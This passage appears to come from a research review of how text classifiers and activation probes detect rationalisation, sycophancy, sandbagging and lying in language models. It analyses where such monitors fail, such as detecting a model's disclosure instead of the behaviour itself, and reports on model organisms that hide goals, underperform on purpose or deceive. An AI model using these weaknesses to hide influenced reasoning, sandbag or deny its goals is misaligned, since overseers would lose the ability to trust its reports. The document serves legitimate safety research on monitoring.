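A trace that contains "the professor thinks B, so I'll go with B" is easy to classify. But a detector that relies on such remarks is detecting disclosure, so it will miss a rationalisation that doesn't mention its source.

In Young's cases where a model had followed the hint, words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning traces and 28.6% of visible answers. The rates were 93.0% and 0.0% for GPT-OSS-120B, and 99.3% and 79.9% for Qwen3.5-27B. A keyword detector applied to visible answers might therefore work on Qwen3.5-27B but would be useless on GPT-OSS-120B.

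These figures cover only responses that followed the hint, but a model can also write "professor" while rejecting the professor's view. If the word appeared in 87.5% of traces whether or not the hint influenced them, using it to detect influence would give an AUC of 0.5. If it appeared in 87.5% of the influenced traces but only 40% of the others, the AUC would be 0.74.

Mirtaheri and Belkin control for mentions of the hint by discarding traces that contain certain keywords. The keywords have to fit the hint, because filtering on "expert" would miss a trace that mentions a Stanford professor but might remove one about expert witnesses in a law question. Researchers could also keep all the traces and report results separately for those that mention the hint and those that don't, which would show how much a detector's success depends on these mentions.

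### Hedging and negation

Hedging was more common in reasoning written for supplied answers on some datasets and less common on others. Research on truthfulness shows how much a few such features can help a classifier. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Its two-choice version has 790 questions, each with a true and a false answer.

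Their classifier never saw the questions. It used six features of each answer:

- the number of negations
- whether the answer opens with a negation
- the rate of hedging words
- the number of words
- the average length of the words
- the proportion of distinct words

A logistic regression on these features separated true from false answers with an AUC of 0.715. Removing the two negation features lowered the AUC to 0.592, while removing hedging alone lowered it by only 0.007. Negation is a strong clue here because the questions concern misconceptions, so the true answer is often a denial.

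The labels in this audit concern truth, so the audit doesn't show that negation or hedging predicts rationalisation. But the same method would work on reasoning traces. If counts of a few surface features can predict the label, a more elaborate detector with a similar score may have learned nothing beyond those counts. On HaluEval QA, a collection of accurate and hallucinated answers, the six features reached an AUC of 0.973, mainly because the hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3.

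Namjoo and colleagues also developed a way to clean such datasets. They score each pair of answers by how strongly it reinforces the differences the classifier relies on, remove the highest-scoring pair, retrain the classifier and repeat until its AUC falls below a chosen limit. They then restore any pair that doesn't push the AUC back over the limit. For TruthfulQA, this left 476 of the 790 pairs, with an AUC of 0.528.

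### Formatting

The best evidence on formatting is only an analogy, because it comes from work on distinguishing human writing from machine writing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, studied collections of scientific abstracts. In some, the human texts had kept the line breaks of their source files, while the machine texts were mostly single blocks. On one collection, four features (the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes) separated the two with an AUC of 0.996. Double spaces alone would almost have been enough, since they occurred in every human abstract and only 2.2% of the machine ones.

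A shortcut in the data doesn't prove that a particular detector uses it. To test whether detectors do, Voznyuk and Grabovoy reformatted machine-written abstracts to look like the human ones without changing a word. As a placebo, they also reformatted them in the usual machine style. On the three collections with the strongest formatting differences, the human style reversed 42% to 58% of one public detector's correct identifications, after subtracting the reversals caused by the placebo. That detector had recognised fewer than half of the machine texts before the reformatting. The scores of another detector, RADAR, barely changed on average.

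Rationalised and genuine reasoning traces could differ in surface features such as formatting if they come from different prompts, as in datasets with supplied answers, or from different software. This could distort a comparison between text classifiers and activation probes. A typical TF-IDF classifier discards line breaks and punctuation, but a language model usually receives them as tokens, so a probe could use formatting that the classifier doesn't receive. The probe's higher accuracy would then look like evidence of information available only inside the model.

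Researchers can control for formatting differences by converting all traces to one format before training. For a probe, they would also have to run the converted text through the model again, because the stored activations reflect the original formatting. In Voznyuk and Grabovoy's experiments, this kind of conversion reduced the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar data from 0.32 to 0.22.

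### Shortcuts in activations

Probes can use the same shortcuts as text classifiers. Namjoo and colleagues used nine language models to turn TruthfulQA answers into vectors and trained a logistic regression on each set of vectors, much as one would train a linear probe. They tested these classifiers on 131 new pairs with the usual cues reversed, so that the false answers were longer and contained the hedges and negations.

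Five of the nine classifiers did worse than chance. The one based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer 26.7% of the time. Training it on the cleaned dataset instead raised its score to 45.0%, still below chance. Training on random subsets of the same size gave an average of 24.2%, so the improvement did not come from using less data. On 131 naturally written pairs, the two versions scored 63.4% and 61.1%, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the problem.

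Probes also have their own shortcut, which Ivanova and colleagues call text inversion. Late activations can carry earlier text, such as "the professor thinks B", that a monitor never receives.

In Mirtaheri and Belkin's hint-recovery experiment, probes at the end of the reasoning could still identify the hinted option with over 86% accuracy in every setting for Qwen and Gemma. Accuracy was also high when the model had chosen a different option, which counts against the simpler explanation that the probes only detect the answer the model is about to give.

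To give the text and activation detectors the same information, researchers can either give the text detector the prompt and any earlier text, or recompute the activations from only the text that the text detector receives. Recomputing them tests whether activations are a better representation of the same text, but the recomputed activations are not the ones that produced the answer.

### Controls in order

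Matching can hide real evidence of rationalisation, such as missing checks. A model that rationalises may write shorter traces because it skips the checks that solving the problem would require. Matching on length would then favour rationalised traces with unusually many checks and honest traces with unusually few, so a detector that looks for missing checks would score lower on the matched traces. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their cleaning method, since a negation may be the right answer to the question.

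The following order puts the controls that remove no traces before those that do:

1. Split the data by question before training or tuning anything, and keep all reruns and hinted versions of a question together.
2. Give text and activation detectors the same material, including the prompt.
3. Convert all traces to one format, then recompute the activations.
4. Report results separately for right and wrong answers, and for traces that do and don't mention the hint.
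5. Train simple baselines on length, hedging and negation, on the question alone, and on the model's entropy without the hint. Report their AUCs beside the detector's.
6. Where a baseline beats chance, compare traces within the same question or match them on that feature. Start with features that the hint could not have affected, such as the model's uncertainty without it.
7. Retrain the baselines on the matched data to check that they have fallen to about 0.5.
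8. Report the detector's score before and after matching, with the number of traces lost. If the score falls, test whether the feature is a shortcut by reversing it, for example with rationalised traces that are longer than the others instead of shorter.

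## How much activations add to a classifier trained on the text

The gain over text is how much a detector that uses both text and activations outperforms the best text-only detector trained on the same labels. Most researchers estimate it by training a probe and a text classifier separately, then subtracting the classifier's AUC from the probe's. This is only a first approximation, because it measures the effect of replacing the text with activations rather than adding activations to it.

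Suppose a probe and a text classifier each have an AUC of 0.76, so that subtraction gives a gain of zero. If their scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best weighted sum of the two scores has

AUC = Φ(√(1/(1 + ρ)))

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores among traces of the same kind. If ρ = 1, the detectors make the same mistakes and the combination stays at 0.76. At ρ = 0.5 it reaches 0.79, and at ρ = 0 it reaches 0.84. The real gain could therefore be zero or 0.08, and the separate AUCs don't reveal which.

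A probe can improve on a text classifier even when the probe is the worse detector. If the text classifier scored 0.86 and its errors were unrelated to those of the 0.76 probe, the best combination would score 0.90, a gain of 0.04. Subtracting the text classifier's score from the probe's would instead give −0.10.

### Adding activations to the text classifier

A better test is to add the activations to the text classifier and measure the improvement on held-out cases. One way is to train the text classifier and the probe on the same traces, then fit a small logistic regression that takes their two scores as inputs. The regression must be fitted on traces that neither detector was trained on. A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training traces almost perfectly, so a regression fitted on those same traces would give the probe's score too much weight.

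The gain is the AUC of the combined classifier minus the AUC of the text classifier, both measured on the same held-out questions. Researchers can estimate a confidence interval for the gain by resampling the test questions with replacement many times and measuring how much the difference varies. This is more precise than comparing separate intervals for the two AUCs, because a question that is hard for both classifiers lowers both scores, and this effect partly cancels in the difference.

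Choosing the best of many probes inflates small gains. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used probes on activations from the end of the question to predict whether a small model would refuse the question or answer it wrongly. The best probe was more accurate than the strongest of four classifiers based on the question by 16.3 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, 7.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B.

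For Qwen, Kazei compared the best of 29 layers with the best of only four text classifiers, and warns that this makes the expected difference slightly positive even if activations add nothing. If every score had an independent random error of 2 points, the best of 29 would be about 4 points too high and the best of four about 2. The real bias is smaller because neighbouring layers give similar results, but it still matters for a gain as small as 2 points. Choosing the layer on separate validation questions removes this bias.

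McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, combined detectors to recognise conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Their probes used activations from Llama-3.3-70B. Their text detectors included language models fine-tuned on the same synthetic conversations as the probes, and others that were only prompted. GPT-4o labelled the six test datasets.

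The combined detector sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to the text detector and averaged the two scores. A conversation with a probe score of 0.55 and a text score of 0.85 would get 0.70. The combination had a higher average AUC than either detector alone for every text detector in the main comparison except the strongest. It helped even with a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Gemma model that was worse than the probe.

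McKenzie and colleagues infer that probes and text detectors make different kinds of error. That is probably right, but averaging two imperfect detectors often helps even when both use the same information, because some of their random errors cancel out. The fine-tuned detectors varied considerably between training runs, so averaging two text detectors might have helped too. That control would show how much of the improvement depends on activations.

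The only text detector that the probe didn't improve was a prompted copy of Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations the probe used.

### Sycophantic answers

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained a TF-IDF classifier as a control for their probes. Each of their conversations begins with a user's false claim, for example that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria. The assistant corrects it, and the user objects with a stock phrase such as "That's not correct." Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-3-12B then writes a reply that either gives in or keeps to the correction. In a second version, the user states an opinion instead.

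GPT-5-mini wrote the opening exchanges and cut each reply down to the part that stated a position. GPT-5 then labelled the conversations. After the researchers balanced the lengths, each of the four datasets contained 1,000 conversations, half of them sycophantic. The probes used activations from the end of the reply, and TF-IDF used its words.

| Model and subject | TF-IDF, AUC | Probe, AUC | Difference |
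|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, facts | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Gemma, facts | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Gemma, opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

(In their text, Baez and colleagues give the range for Gemma as 0.01 to 0.03.)

These AUCs are averages over five random splits of the data, reported without confidence intervals. Each split leaves 100 conversations for testing, so a single AUC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03. Averaging over splits reduces the error, but the Gemma differences still can't be distinguished from zero using the published figures. The difference of 0.08 for Llama is harder to attribute to chance. TF-IDF put 16% of pairs in the wrong order, and the probe 8%.

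GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the conversations, so whatever distinguishes the two classes must be in the text, and a text classifier as capable as GPT-5 could reproduce most of the labels. The probe's advantage comes from what a word count misses, such as whether a reply that opens with an apology goes on to concede the point, and isn't evidence of information hidden from readers. Some of the labels are also doubtful, since a human annotator agreed with 88% of them in a sample of 100.

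The high TF-IDF scores are weak evidence that a text classifier can detect rationalisation. The label records whether the model openly gave in, and phrases such as "you're absolutely right" are direct evidence of that. A model that rationalises can argue for the user's position in its trace without conceding anything to the user.

The comparison also covers only test data similar to the training data. A Llama probe trained on factual claims scored 0.61 on opinions, compared with 0.92 for a probe trained on opinions. Baez and colleagues don't report transfer scores for TF-IDF, so their results don't show whether the advantage of activations grows or shrinks on conversations unlike those in the training data.

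### Errors predicted from the first step

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report a larger difference. They had models solve mathematics problems step by step and trained probes to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. They labelled each answer by comparing it with the known solution, so nobody had to judge the reasoning. They trained the probes on 100 problems separate from the test problems.

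Qwen2.5-3B is the only model with a reported text control. A probe on its activations at the first reasoning step had an AUC of 0.787, which is 0.197 higher than the 0.590 scored by a TF-IDF classifier on the words of that step. The correct and incorrect traces didn't differ significantly at that step in length or in how many numbers they contained, and hardly any hedged.

A real difference seems likely, but it could be much smaller than 0.197. The probe's 95% interval runs from 0.634 to 0.840, so its lower end is only 0.044 above the text score, an AUC of 0.59 reported without an interval. Yuan and colleagues give the sample size as 89 in one table and 200 in another. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the text score would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.12 on 89 traces and 0.08 on 200.

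The text classifier also had only the words of the first step, while the activations could reflect the whole problem. A first step that begins "Let x be the number of" gives little idea of how hard the problem is. A text classifier that also had the text of the problem might identify the difficult ones.

Yuan and colleagues did test whether problem difficulty explains the results of their main probe, which uses the end of the trace. They generated five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. With Qwen2.5-3B, 18 problems produced both kinds, and the average error score was 0.481 for the wrong traces and 0.278 for the right ones. The probe therefore picks up something besides difficulty by the end of the trace. This doesn't establish how much of the first-step difference would remain in the same test.

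The size of the training set may matter too. If the TF-IDF classifier was trained on the same 100 problems as the probe, most mathematical terms appeared only a few times in its training data. The probe could learn more from so few examples because it used representations that Qwen had already learned from large amounts of text. A fairer text baseline would also start from a pretrained language model.

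The experiment by Yuan and colleagues supports the claim that the model's activations help predict failure. This is weaker than their own description, in which the model detects its own errors and conceals them. When they changed the activations along the direction the probe had learned, accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and strong changes made the smaller model worse.

An error isn't a rationalisation, since a model can reason towards an answer it hasn't yet settled on and still make a mistake. For rationalisation, the result suggests only that activations early in a trace might make something easy to detect that word counts from the same step miss.

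### The point where deception becomes likely

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, use far more data and a harder test. They put four reasoning models in five situations that reward deception, without telling the models to deceive. In one, a car seller knows about defects that the buyer doesn't. In another, a job candidate can invent a better competing offer. The rules of each situation determine whether the outcome counts as deceptive.

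To find out when a model becomes committed, they cut a trace after a given sentence, generated 50 continuations from that point and counted the share that ended in deception. If p(k) is this share after sentence k, the change due to that sentence is

Δₖ = p(k) − p(k − 1)

A sentence marks a deceptive commitment if Δₖ is above 0.3. For example, if 10 of 50 continuations were deceptive before the sentence and 35 of 50 after it, the share rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and Δₖ is 0.5. With 50 continuations, the standard error is at most 0.07 for each share and at most 0.10 for the difference between two shares, so the threshold is about three standard errors.

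The dataset contains 100,000 traces and about 1.46 million sentence positions. For each test, Merrill and Srivastava trained an ensemble of decision trees on four situations and predicted commitments in the fifth. They used the same kind of classifier for words and for activations. The table gives AUCs with standard errors, and for each model it uses the better of their two TF-IDF versions.

| Model | TF-IDF | Activations | Difference |
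|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.482 ± 0.010 | 0.645 ± 0.014 | 0.163 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 0.491 ± 0.023 | 0.705 ± 0.022 | 0.214 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 0.544 ± 0.016 | 0.714 ± 0.016 | 0.170 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 0.542 ± 0.025 | 0.653 ± 0.014 | 0.111 |

If the errors are independent, even the smallest difference is nearly four standard errors from zero. Subtraction is also less of a problem here than usual, because a text classifier near chance can add little to a combined classifier. Activations clearly add something to TF-IDF in this setting, but many commitments still go undetected, and five situations are a small sample to generalise from.

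The low text scores may be due more to TF-IDF than to the text. A seller who commits to hiding a defect uses different words from a candidate who invents an offer, so weights learned from one situation help little with the other, though a reader can understand both. Merrill and Srivastava showed paid online workers 100 excerpts that stopped just before the commitment, and a majority vote predicted deception in 26.1% of cases. This rose to 78.7% when the excerpts included the commitment sentence.

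All of these excerpts came from traces that ended in deception, so the study doesn't measure how often readers would raise false alarms. But it suggests that much of the evidence is visible in the text. A fine-tuned language model might find that evidence in unfamiliar situations too, and adding activations to such a model could then yield a gain far smaller than 0.11 to 0.21.

Deceptive commitment is closer to rationalisation than error is, because it concerns when an outcome becomes fixed, and text written after that point could be justifying a decision already made. However, the labels record a jump in the probability of deception, and a model may openly plan to deceive without rationalising anything. Some labels also count honest mistakes as deception. In a task where the model guides someone through a maze, any move off the shortest path is labelled deceptive.

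### Before and after the reasoning

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B read a conversation between several people and decide whether to speak or stay silent. The label is the model's own decision, so the study is more about when a conclusion becomes fixed than whether the decision was right.

Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664 ± 0.034, compared with 0.631 ± 0.053 for a TF-IDF classifier on the conversation. The difference of 0.033 is no larger than the spread of either score. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976 ± 0.045.

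The text classifier had the conversation but not the reasoning, so the difference between 0.631 and 0.976 includes the effect of everything the model wrote in its reasoning. It therefore doesn't measure how much activations add to text. If a trace ends with "I should stay silent", a classifier that counts words could predict the decision from that sentence. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at the end of the trace may only recover what the model has just written.

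They also tested probes partway through the reasoning. With 196 examples, the AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 at the 25%, 50% and 75% points and rose sharply only at the end. This could mean that the model forms its decision late, as they suggest, or that the decision appears in the text late. A text classifier given the conversation and the same portion of the reasoning would help distinguish these explanations.

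In another version of the model, fine-tuned to answer without any reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt and the text classifier scored 0.621. This comparison is fairer because both detectors had the conversation and there was no reasoning to read. But the next token is the decision, so the probe uses the vector from which the model is about to compute its answer. A near-perfect score is therefore unsurprising.

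### What text and activations can contain

This last result also shows how activations can greatly outperform text without adding any information. Anyone with the conversation and the model's weights could run the model and get the decision. TF-IDF scored only 0.621 because it couldn't do that computation.

The same holds for activations in general. For a model with weights θ, the activations R are a fixed function of the prompt P and the text T generated so far:

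R = f(P, T; θ)

Sampling makes the choice of each token random, but the chosen tokens are part of T. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, somebody with P, T and θ can recompute every activation exactly. For any label Y and a given model,

I(Y; R | P, T) = 0

Once the prompt and the text are known, the activations add no information about the label. Even without access to the weights, a text detector with unlimited data and computing power could match any probe by learning the function f from examples, but in practice it would never see enough of them.

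The equation requires the whole prompt and the full trace. An outside auditor may be missing part of either, for example when a company shows users only a summary of the reasoning. The activations would then contain information that the auditor's text does not.

When both detectors have the full text, the gain depends on what a limited detector can extract. Xu and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Let V be the set of detectors that one is willing to consider, such as all logistic regressions on word counts. The uncertainty that remains about a label Y after seeing an input X is the average loss of the best detector in V:

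H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | X)

where f(Y | X) is the probability that the detector gives to the true label. The usable information in X is the reduction in this loss compared with the best guess that ignores X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For a smaller V, it also depends on the form of the input. A message and its encrypted version contain the same information for a reader with unlimited computing power, but a reader who can't break the code can use only the plain one. Computation can therefore increase usable information, although it can't increase mutual information. A language model's layers may do this by turning a complicated pattern in the text into a direction that a linear probe can detect.

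In these terms, the gain over text is

H_V(Y | text) − H_V(Y | text and activations)

Suppose a response counts as motivated if the hinted option, A or B, differs from the option the model first preferred. Suppose also that the text shows both the hint and the first preference, and that the four combinations are equally common. The text then contains one bit of information about the label, which is enough to determine it. But a classifier that gives each word its own weight extracts zero bits, because neither A nor B is more common in one class than in the other.

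If the model computes whether the hint matches the preference and stores the result along one direction, a linear probe extracts the full bit, and the measured gain is one bit. A text classifier with a separate term for each combination of hint and preference also extracts the full bit, so the gain falls to zero even though the model, traces and labels are the same. The one-bit gain therefore came entirely from the first text classifier's lack of these terms.

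A linear probe may understate what activations could add to a text classifier. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, point out that restricting the kind of probe can make a property look accessible or inaccessible even when the represented information is the same. On a task that required comparing tokens, probes that could multiply activations together had AUCs 0.168 to 0.200 higher than linear probes.

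Researchers should therefore name the text baseline behind each result and report several baselines, for example TF-IDF, a fine-tuned small language model and a fine-tuned copy of the monitored model, each given the full prompt and trace. If activations add nothing over the fine-tuned copy but still improve on the other baselines, they may still allow rationalisation to be detected with less compute. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs about 16 billion. This comparison assumes that the activations are already available from running the monitored model.

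Angdembay and colleagues and Ivanova and colleagues studied rationalisation itself, but with weaker text baselines than these. A stronger text classifier would probably reduce the gains they measured, while a detector combining text and activations could reveal a contribution from activations that is missed by subtracting one score from the other. The measured gains are therefore neither upper nor lower bounds on what activations add.

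## What happens to probes when the textual evidence is removed

A probe can outperform a text classifier and still depend on what the model writes. Suppose a model writes "I'll get this one wrong on purpose" and then gives a wrong answer. The activations at that sentence represent its meaning, so a probe can learn to recognise such statements. It would then detect descriptions of the behaviour and miss a model that did the same thing without writing about it.

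*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests whether probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias depend on revealing text, by filtering out the tokens that contain it before scoring the probes. This text can appear in the system prompt or the chain of thought. It might be an instruction to fail a test, a remark about wanting to please the user, or a remark that an applicant's background counts against them. Filtering is already standard in tests of monitors that read a model's output, because sandbagging is easy to detect when the monitor's input includes an instruction to underperform.

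Filtering out the textual evidence lowered the probes' AUC by between 0.08 and 0.38, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained model organisms, which are models deliberately given a behaviour for study. These never put the behaviour into words, so there was nothing to filter. For bias, the AUC was 0.58 on the model organisms, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test. For sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, it was 0.51 compared with 0.89, so the probe did no better than chance.

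### Why a lower score is ambiguous

A fall in AUC shows what a probe relied on, but the activations may contain a signal that the probe never learned to use. Suppose each activation vector has two useful entries. The first is higher by 3 when the text reveals the behaviour, the second is higher by 1 when the behaviour occurs, and both have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the text always reveals the behaviour when it occurs in the training data, the best linear probe weights the entries 3 to 1, and its AUC is almost 1.

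On traces without the revealing text, only the second entry differs between the classes. The probe still weights the first entry three times as heavily, so noise in that entry lowers the AUC to 0.67. A probe retrained on such traces would give the first entry no weight and reach an AUC of 0.92. Retraining on filtered data is therefore the first thing to try before concluding that activations add no information beyond the text.

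*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger fall for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing the most predictive words lowered their AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10, which shows that the probes depended heavily on vocabulary. But a probe that had only lost information would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe ranked over 90% of pairs of malicious and harmless requests in the wrong order, so the edited text must have contained a misleading cue. A cleaner test in the same study, which used malicious and harmless prompts that share their vocabulary, also exposed weaknesses in ordinary probes.

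Filtering may also remove too little, because later activations can carry information from earlier text. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) placed either an honest or a deceptive instruction in the prompt and inserted replies that gave no answer. A probe that used only tokens from the reply still identified the instruction, with an AUC of 0.989 to 1.000. On new episodes and new wordings of the instruction, its AUC was between 0.66 and 0.95. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) found that surrounding tokens need only one or two layers of attention to take up the information a model needs to copy an entity from its prompt. A filtered probe could therefore still be using the deleted text, in which case the measured loss understates its dependence on text.

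Removing the text can also lead to the opposite error, which is to conclude that a probe relied only on the words when it did not. At a sentence such as "B looks right, but the user prefers A", the activations may represent both the words and a real change in the model's preference. Deleting the sentence removes both, so the probe's score falls even if it was using the change in preference.

Several experiments could tell these explanations apart:

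- Delete the same number of unrevealing tokens from similar positions. If the score falls just as far, the words themselves were not the reason.
- Block later tokens from attending to the deleted passage, and leave every other connection in place. If the score falls further, later activations were carrying information from that passage.
- Repeat the blocking on harmless texts that contain the same passage, such as a translation exercise. This matters because blocking can also disrupt a behaviour that the passage caused. If the probe flags the harmless texts until the passage is blocked, it was responding to the text.
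- Replace the revealing words with neutral ones and keep the cases in which the model still behaves the same way. A probe that still works at those positions is using something other than the words.

The model organisms avoid the problem of leftover text, but training may teach them to give wrong answers without first working out the right ones. They may then have no internal state that resembles deliberate underperformance. In that case, a probe trained on a model that was following instructions to underperform would not find the pattern it was trained to detect. Training a second probe on the model organism's own responses would show whether its activations contain a usable signal.

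### When two labels coincide in training

Probes most easily learn the wrong feature when the training data don't distinguish it from the right one. In Jayabahu's main experiment, the system prompt states a secret value of 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model has to give the true value if the user is an ally and the opposite value if the user is a rival.

On ally trials, the true value and the answer that the game requires are identical. A probe trained on these trials to predict the truth therefore gets exactly the same labels as one trained to predict the required answer. On rival trials the two are opposites, so for any probe

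AUC for the truth = 1 − AUC for the required answer

A version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to every rival still encoded the true value in its activations. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials recovered it with an AUC of 1.000, while a probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUC of 0.006 on the same activations.

The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, some of them labelled lies, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the labels. The probe could also have been reading a copy of the value stated in the prompt. In a harder version, where the model had to infer the value from a comparison, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. That delay suggests it wasn't simply picking up a word from the prompt.

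Ordinary validation can't expose this problem. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

### Lie detectors under role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for coinciding labels in published probes. They had three models answer 1,486 factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count the character's false answers as lies because they contradict what the model says by default.

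Most probes separated the two sets of answers well, but they could have done so from the prompt alone. The researchers therefore inserted both answers after the same character prompt, so that a probe could no longer use the prompt to tell them apart. This also made the true answer the one that was out of character.

They also built three tests in which the false answer has a property that usually belongs to the true one. In the first, a scoring game makes the false answer more probable. In the second, the model plays a character who privately holds the false belief. In the third, only the false answer follows the formatting instructions. For example, if the prompt asks for a number in square brackets, the two possible answers to 7 + 6 are "(13)" and "[11]".

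The results for Llama 3.3 70B include these AUCs:

| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
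| The same statements plus forced-opposite questions | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

The last row shows the proposed remedy, forced-opposite questions. The system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks a question whose true answer is "Yes". The researchers insert each answer in turn and label "Yes" as honest. Because the true answer violates the instruction and is improbable, a probe that tracks obedience or probability gets these examples wrong and has to learn something else.

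The last two rows differ only in these added questions, so the comparison is convincing. The perfect formatting score is weaker evidence because the researchers designed the training data to remove that confusion. The rise from 0.885 to 0.975 on the character prompts is better evidence, although those prompts also push the model towards false answers, much as the forced-opposite questions do.

Obedience can't fully explain the failures under role-play. The probes in the third and fourth rows did very badly on the formatting test but well on the character prompts. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three special tests but only 0.171 on the character prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain. Their own probe averaged at least 0.900 on all three models, but on Gemma 3 27B it scored only 0.693 for a Harry Potter wizard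 when both answers followed the same prompt. They tested only single-turn conversations and models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Data on rationalisation need the same treatment, because a probe may otherwise learn only to detect agreement with the user. The equivalent of a forced-opposite question would be a trace in which the model agrees with the user but would have reached the same answer for the same reasons without knowing the user's view.

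### Detecting a behaviour or its description

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published deception probes by asking models to translate, paraphrase or recite deceptive lines, to be openly sarcastic, and to play "wrong answers only". They labelled all the outputs honest because none was meant to mislead, but the probes often flagged them as deceptive.

Whether some of these cases count as lying depends on the definition. Gupta and colleagues treat a medieval peasant's false beliefs as honest role-play, whereas von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false beliefs as lies. A probe that flagged both characters would be wrong in the first study and right in the second. Translation and recital are less ambiguous tests because the model only passes on someone else's words.

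For rationalisation, the possible cases form a grid:

| | The text reveals an influence | The text reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The influence fixed the answer** | "The professor says B, so I'll argue for B" | An argument for B that never mentions the professor |
| **The influence did not fix the answer** | The model mentions the professor but reaches B independently | An ordinary argument for B |

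A dataset with only the top-left and bottom-right cases can't distinguish a detector of rationalisation from a detector of remarks about influence. Adding the other two cases separates them, because a detector of remarks raises a false alarm at the bottom left, where there is a remark but no rationalisation, and misses the rationalisation at the top right, where there is no remark.

Probes can sometimes stay accurate when a text's wording is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used them to predict what capabilities a request would require of an AI system. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the probes were 79% accurate on the property the cues targeted, while two of the stronger text baselines reached about 62%. But the requests still contained the information needed for the right answer, so this task is easier than detecting an influence that the text doesn't mention.

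### The best evidence for detection without textual clues

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, give the strongest evidence against the view that probes only recognise text. They trained probes on 152,980 transcripts in which the context shows whether the model's statement is false, then tested them on transcripts where it doesn't. In one test, two model organisms denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, a probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUC of 0.995.

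The denials came from models with different weights, so their activations would differ anyway. But the probe wasn't trained to tell the models apart, and with a threshold chosen on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Wording alone can't easily explain this result.

Other results were less consistent. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight model organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one that underperformed at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal, because putting an example of the behaviour in the context raised the AUC to 0.93. But the example also supplies textual evidence, so the higher score doesn't show that the probe can detect silent sandbagging.

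Another test is closer to rationalisation. The researchers chose exam questions that a model answered the same way in all ten attempts, then added an answer key that gave a different answer. They kept responses that didn't mention the key, removed the reasoning, and asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. They scored the probe by the difference between its outputs for an inserted "Yes" and an inserted "No". For Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the best probes were almost perfect.

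This test shares a weakness with some of the earlier hint experiments. Only the responses that switched match the key, so a probe could do well just by detecting a match.

The activations may not have been necessary either. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the probabilities the model assigned to an admission and a denial. This comparison was almost perfect for the same Qwen models in the test with the answer key. Across the eight model organisms, its median AUC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The method requires access to the model's output probabilities but no trained probe.

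Lie detectors may also fail to recognise rationalisation, because these probes depend on the model representing its own statement as false. One model organism recommended a fictional cloud company to business customers and denied doing so, and the probe detected those lies with an AUC of 0.997. When the prompt said the customer was on the free plan, where the model had learned to behave normally, the AUC for denials of the same goal fell to 0.75. The researchers suggest that the model didn't "believe" it had the goal in that context. A model that rationalises may likewise not represent that it was influenced, so its account of its reasons would be mistaken but not a lie.

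### What a probe would have to survive

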